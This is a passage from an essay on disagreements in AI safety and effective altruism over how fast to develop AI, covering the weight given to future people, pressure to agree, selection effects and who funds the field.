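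The critics mostly made this second argument. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute directly to runaway growth in intelligence. Jan Kulveit objected that Mechanize had no sensible plan to stop people gradually losing influence over an automated economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, defended the company at first because he preferred specialised AI to general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that Mechanize's product was among the least specialised he had heard a company pitch, since it would teach AI to handle long, vaguely defined tasks.

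Even if everyone accepted the founders' dates, they would still disagree about values. Mowshowitz writes that Besiroglu and Erdil seem happy to hand AI systems control over almost all real resources and the future. Most of their critics would call that a catastrophe whenever it happened.

### Habryka's argument about future people

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". In the comments, he complained that people in the field get absorbed in disputing whether AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone or only about 25%, and then sound hesitant when an elected official asks what they think. He thought both camps could honestly say that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop.

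One commenter on *A case for courage* declined to say so, writing that from the 25% perspective there are many possible worlds in which a coalition to stop AI makes matters much worse. The commenter gave the example of Iranian leftists who said only that the Shah's regime should end, when what replaced it mattered enormously. Another participant answered that many people with this worry would stop AI if they could do it well, yet end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake to make. The exchange was about how large the risk is and what a campaign to stop AI would lead to, and nobody in it appealed to future generations.

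Future generations came up when the discussion turned to people who work at AI companies. An Anthropic employee said taking such a job requires less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though the consequences can be much worse. The employee worked on making AI more capable, believing that this reduced existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%. A critic replied that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion.

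Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said that extinction would be far worse than eight billion deaths because the future could be so much bigger. When someone asked why this mattered, given how likely he thought extinction was, he answered that the case against rushing to build AGI is much less obvious without future people. He argued that anyone who ignores them should mainly want immortality for the present generation, and that AGI is probably the best way to get it. If safe AGI would take more than fifty years, he said, most people alive today would die waiting, so someone who cares only about them should probably accept a rushed version with anything under a 50% chance of killing everyone.

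He supported this with a ChatGPT table estimating what share of people now alive will have died by various dates. It gives 49% by 2055 and 86% by 2075, which both look too high. The death rate used earlier to recalculate Bostrom's model, 0.7% rising by 4% a year, gives about a third by 2055 and two-thirds by 2075. Fewer people would therefore die during a wait than Habryka suggested, though the number would still be very large.

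Habryka did not recommend rushing. He considered it unreasonable to ignore future people, and he put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at well over 50%. But he said that if he did not care about the future, he would advocate a different mix of policies. He would probably still want AI slowed somewhat, but he would push less hard, and he would consider some measures to slow it harmful on balance. This is the clearest statement in these disputes that counting future people changes how strict a policy someone wants.

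He also argued against judging each year of delay separately. If a society slowed AI only when a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, it could end up accepting a 1% risk every year in return for faster progress. Over a century, that would give it a 63% chance of dying out. Another participant replied that AI presents this choice only once, because there may be no similar gambles after humanity has built superintelligence safely or failed to.

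The same participant thought a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense even for the sake of people now alive. During that time, people could use AI systems of roughly expert human ability under close control for safety research and perhaps to prevent some ordinary deaths. The participant would not support the much longer pauses that MIRI discusses for the sake of people now alive, but saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do even as much as concern for those people justifies. If the world is likely to do less than that, longtermists and others who share this estimate of the danger should want the same next steps, whatever they would do in an ideal world.

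Someone else questioned whether anybody counts only the people alive today. A person might also care about children born over the next ten years, since they will be real people if AI kills everyone in 2035. That is a much smaller commitment than caring about all the descendants those children might have had. Counting the children would barely lengthen an acceptable delay, because about nine-tenths of the people alive in 2035 have already been born.

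| Person | View of the risk | Weight on future people | Preferred pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla | 15% that AI is bad for humans | Some, but less than people now alive | Somewhat faster |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | Superintelligence is about 20 years away | Content for AI to control the future, by Mowshowitz's account | Faster |
| Commenter at "25%" | About 25% | Not stated | Wary of a campaign to stop AI |
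| Habryka | Well over 50% | Very large | Much slower; somewhat slower if only the living counted |

Three of the four differ from one another in more than one column, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Sevilla's and Habryka's hypothetical answers are more useful, because each keeps his own factual beliefs and changes only the moral weights or the size of the benefit. Both answers suggest that moral views affect how long a delay a person will accept.

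### Pressure to agree

If people in AI safety suffer for disagreeing, these debates will make the field look more united than it is. The best-known complaint came from Cremer and Kemp, whose *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the moral outlook behind much research on existential risk. Both worked at centres for that research, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge.

When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote in a forum post that she and her co-author had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The published version was the 28th. More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, and the pair had chosen about half of them expecting them to be sceptical. Some senior scholars warned the pair that they could lose funding from effective altruist sources if they criticised central figures, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer wrote that the more strongly reviewers identified with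 effective altruism, the more negatively they tended to react. Other effective altruists thanked the pair privately but did not want to be named.

This is one side's account, and Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Even unfounded fears can silence people. She also said that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and helped to improve it.

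MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear of their experience, and offered to help fund critical work on effective altruism and longtermism. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Open Philanthropy ran a contest on AI the following year. One of its two top prizes went to an essay arguing that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to an attack on a well-known argument that AI will suddenly escape human control. *Democratising Risk* later became a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

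These responses show that critics can publish and sometimes get paid for it, but not that a junior researcher can safely criticise the people who decide on grants. A prize goes to a few successful critics, and its organisers never hear from people who decided to keep quiet.

In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Barnett predicted that LessWrong users would receive it badly because it "violates a major taboo" by pointing out that pausing AI could gravely harm billions of living people. He has also said that a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company, and that slowing AI has become almost sacred in parts of the movement.

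The insult is some evidence of social punishment, but "taboo" seems too strong a word for the argument itself, which people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have debated at length since at least 2024. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt discussed with Barnett the lives that would be lost to a pause, and Nanda largely conceded his point about long pauses. When Barnett listed his reasons for optimism in 2024, one reader who disagreed with much of the list thanked him for keeping such views in the conversation, and another seconded the thanks. A participant in the 2026 discussion told him he was wrong to suppose that people on LessWrong think mainly about the far future, because many of them dread losing their own families to AI.

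Pressure may also affect estimates of the risk. One forecaster said people in his social circle expected him to accept Soares's argument for a higher p(doom), though he would have preferred to give it only partial weight. Four of McLean's interviewees thought people in AI safety defer too much to a few leading thinkers.

Other pressures make people play down the danger. Sevilla said that Epoch's managers had decided not to discuss AI risk publicly, partly because they disagreed about it and partly because doing so might alienate people who doubt it. Soares complained that people who work on policy hide how worried they are. A researcher who stays silent may be afraid of longtermist colleagues, or of sceptical officials and companies.

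### Who joins and who leaves

A group can become more longtermist through selection, without anyone changing their mind, if longtermists are less likely to leave than other members. In an invented example, 400 longtermists and 600 others join a movement, and each year 5% of the longtermists and 15% of the others leave. After five years about 310 longtermists and 266 others remain, so the longtermist share has risen from 40% to 54%.

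If effective altruism persuades newcomers to become longtermists, its books and talks may be spreading the policies that critics dislike. But if people who disagree leave or never join, the movement is mostly gathering people who already held longtermist views. Both seem to happen. The EA Survey found that many members have switched causes since joining, and that disagreement about causes is a common reason for losing interest. Nobody has followed a group of newcomers for long enough to measure the two effects separately.

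Sevilla helped to found Epoch partly to get clearer evidence about AI risk, and he became more sceptical as he learned more, which is a counterexample to the idea that learning about the risk simply persuades people of it. After the Mechanize founders left, some forum users wanted organisations to hire people who share their values. That would strengthen selection for those values, and the next person whose doubts might grow as Sevilla's did might never be hired. Another user thought that part of the lesson was for funders, who should look at an organisation's work as a whole and not just the proposal they are considering.

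Selection can also make longtermism look more important to policy than it is. People may join AI safety because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think even a small chance of it matters enormously. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 are longtermists and 200 have a high p(doom), and the two traits are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of these traits joins the field, it gains 100 longtermists with a high p(doom), 100 other people with a high p(doom), and 400 longtermists with a low p(doom). Five-sixths of the field is then longtermist, even though longtermism hasn't raised anyone's estimate of the risk. If only people with a high p(doom) wanted a ban, half of its supporters would be longtermists. A count of longtermists in AI safety therefore can't show how many supporters of a ban are longtermists, or why they support it.

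### Who pays for the work

Transformer notes that effective altruism supplied much of the money and talent for early AI safety research, and that the two communities still share donors. The largest of these has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a 2023 review of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese found that it had granted about $336 million for AI safety, roughly 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given away since it began. It spent the most on global health and development.

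The FTX Future Fund was more plainly longtermist. It opened in February 2022 to support projects that improve humanity's long-term prospects, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, biosecurity, effective altruism and other work. It collapsed with the FTX exchange in November. Researchers who wanted its money had a reason to present their work as good for the far future, whether or not that was their reason for doing the work.

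Cremer called for effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies, because a few donors and their advisers could otherwise decide how a whole field develops. This is a good argument about power even if every grant is sensible, since a researcher rejected by one major funder may have no other source of funding.

But Epoch's history shows that grantees don't always end up supporting their funders' goals. According to Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, Open Philanthropy paid mainly for evidence to inform its own forecasts and left Epoch full control over what it published. He said he had rejected topics suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff. Sevilla came to favour faster AI development, and three Epoch researchers left to speed up automation. Some forum users asked whether donors who had paid for safety-related work should get unspent money back. Others thought the funders had received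 the research they paid for.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind AI companies now. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the programme promotes particular policies.

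The fellowships are good evidence of access. An office with little technical expertise may rely heavily on a fellow, and a funder that chooses which kinds of expertise to support can influence what the office pays attention to. To show that longtermism shaped the advice, a reporter would also need to know what the fellows believed before they applied, what they recommended and how that differed from other advisers' advice.

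Financial incentives also draw people in AI safety closer to AI companies. Three of the experts in McLean's interviews thought the field was too close to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which employ many safety researchers. Those researchers may gain financially if their employer succeeds, and their contracts can restrict what they say about it. One forum critic said some people had privately admitted to wanting faster AI in the hope of living forever.

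Opponents of strict regulation are also well funded. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million.
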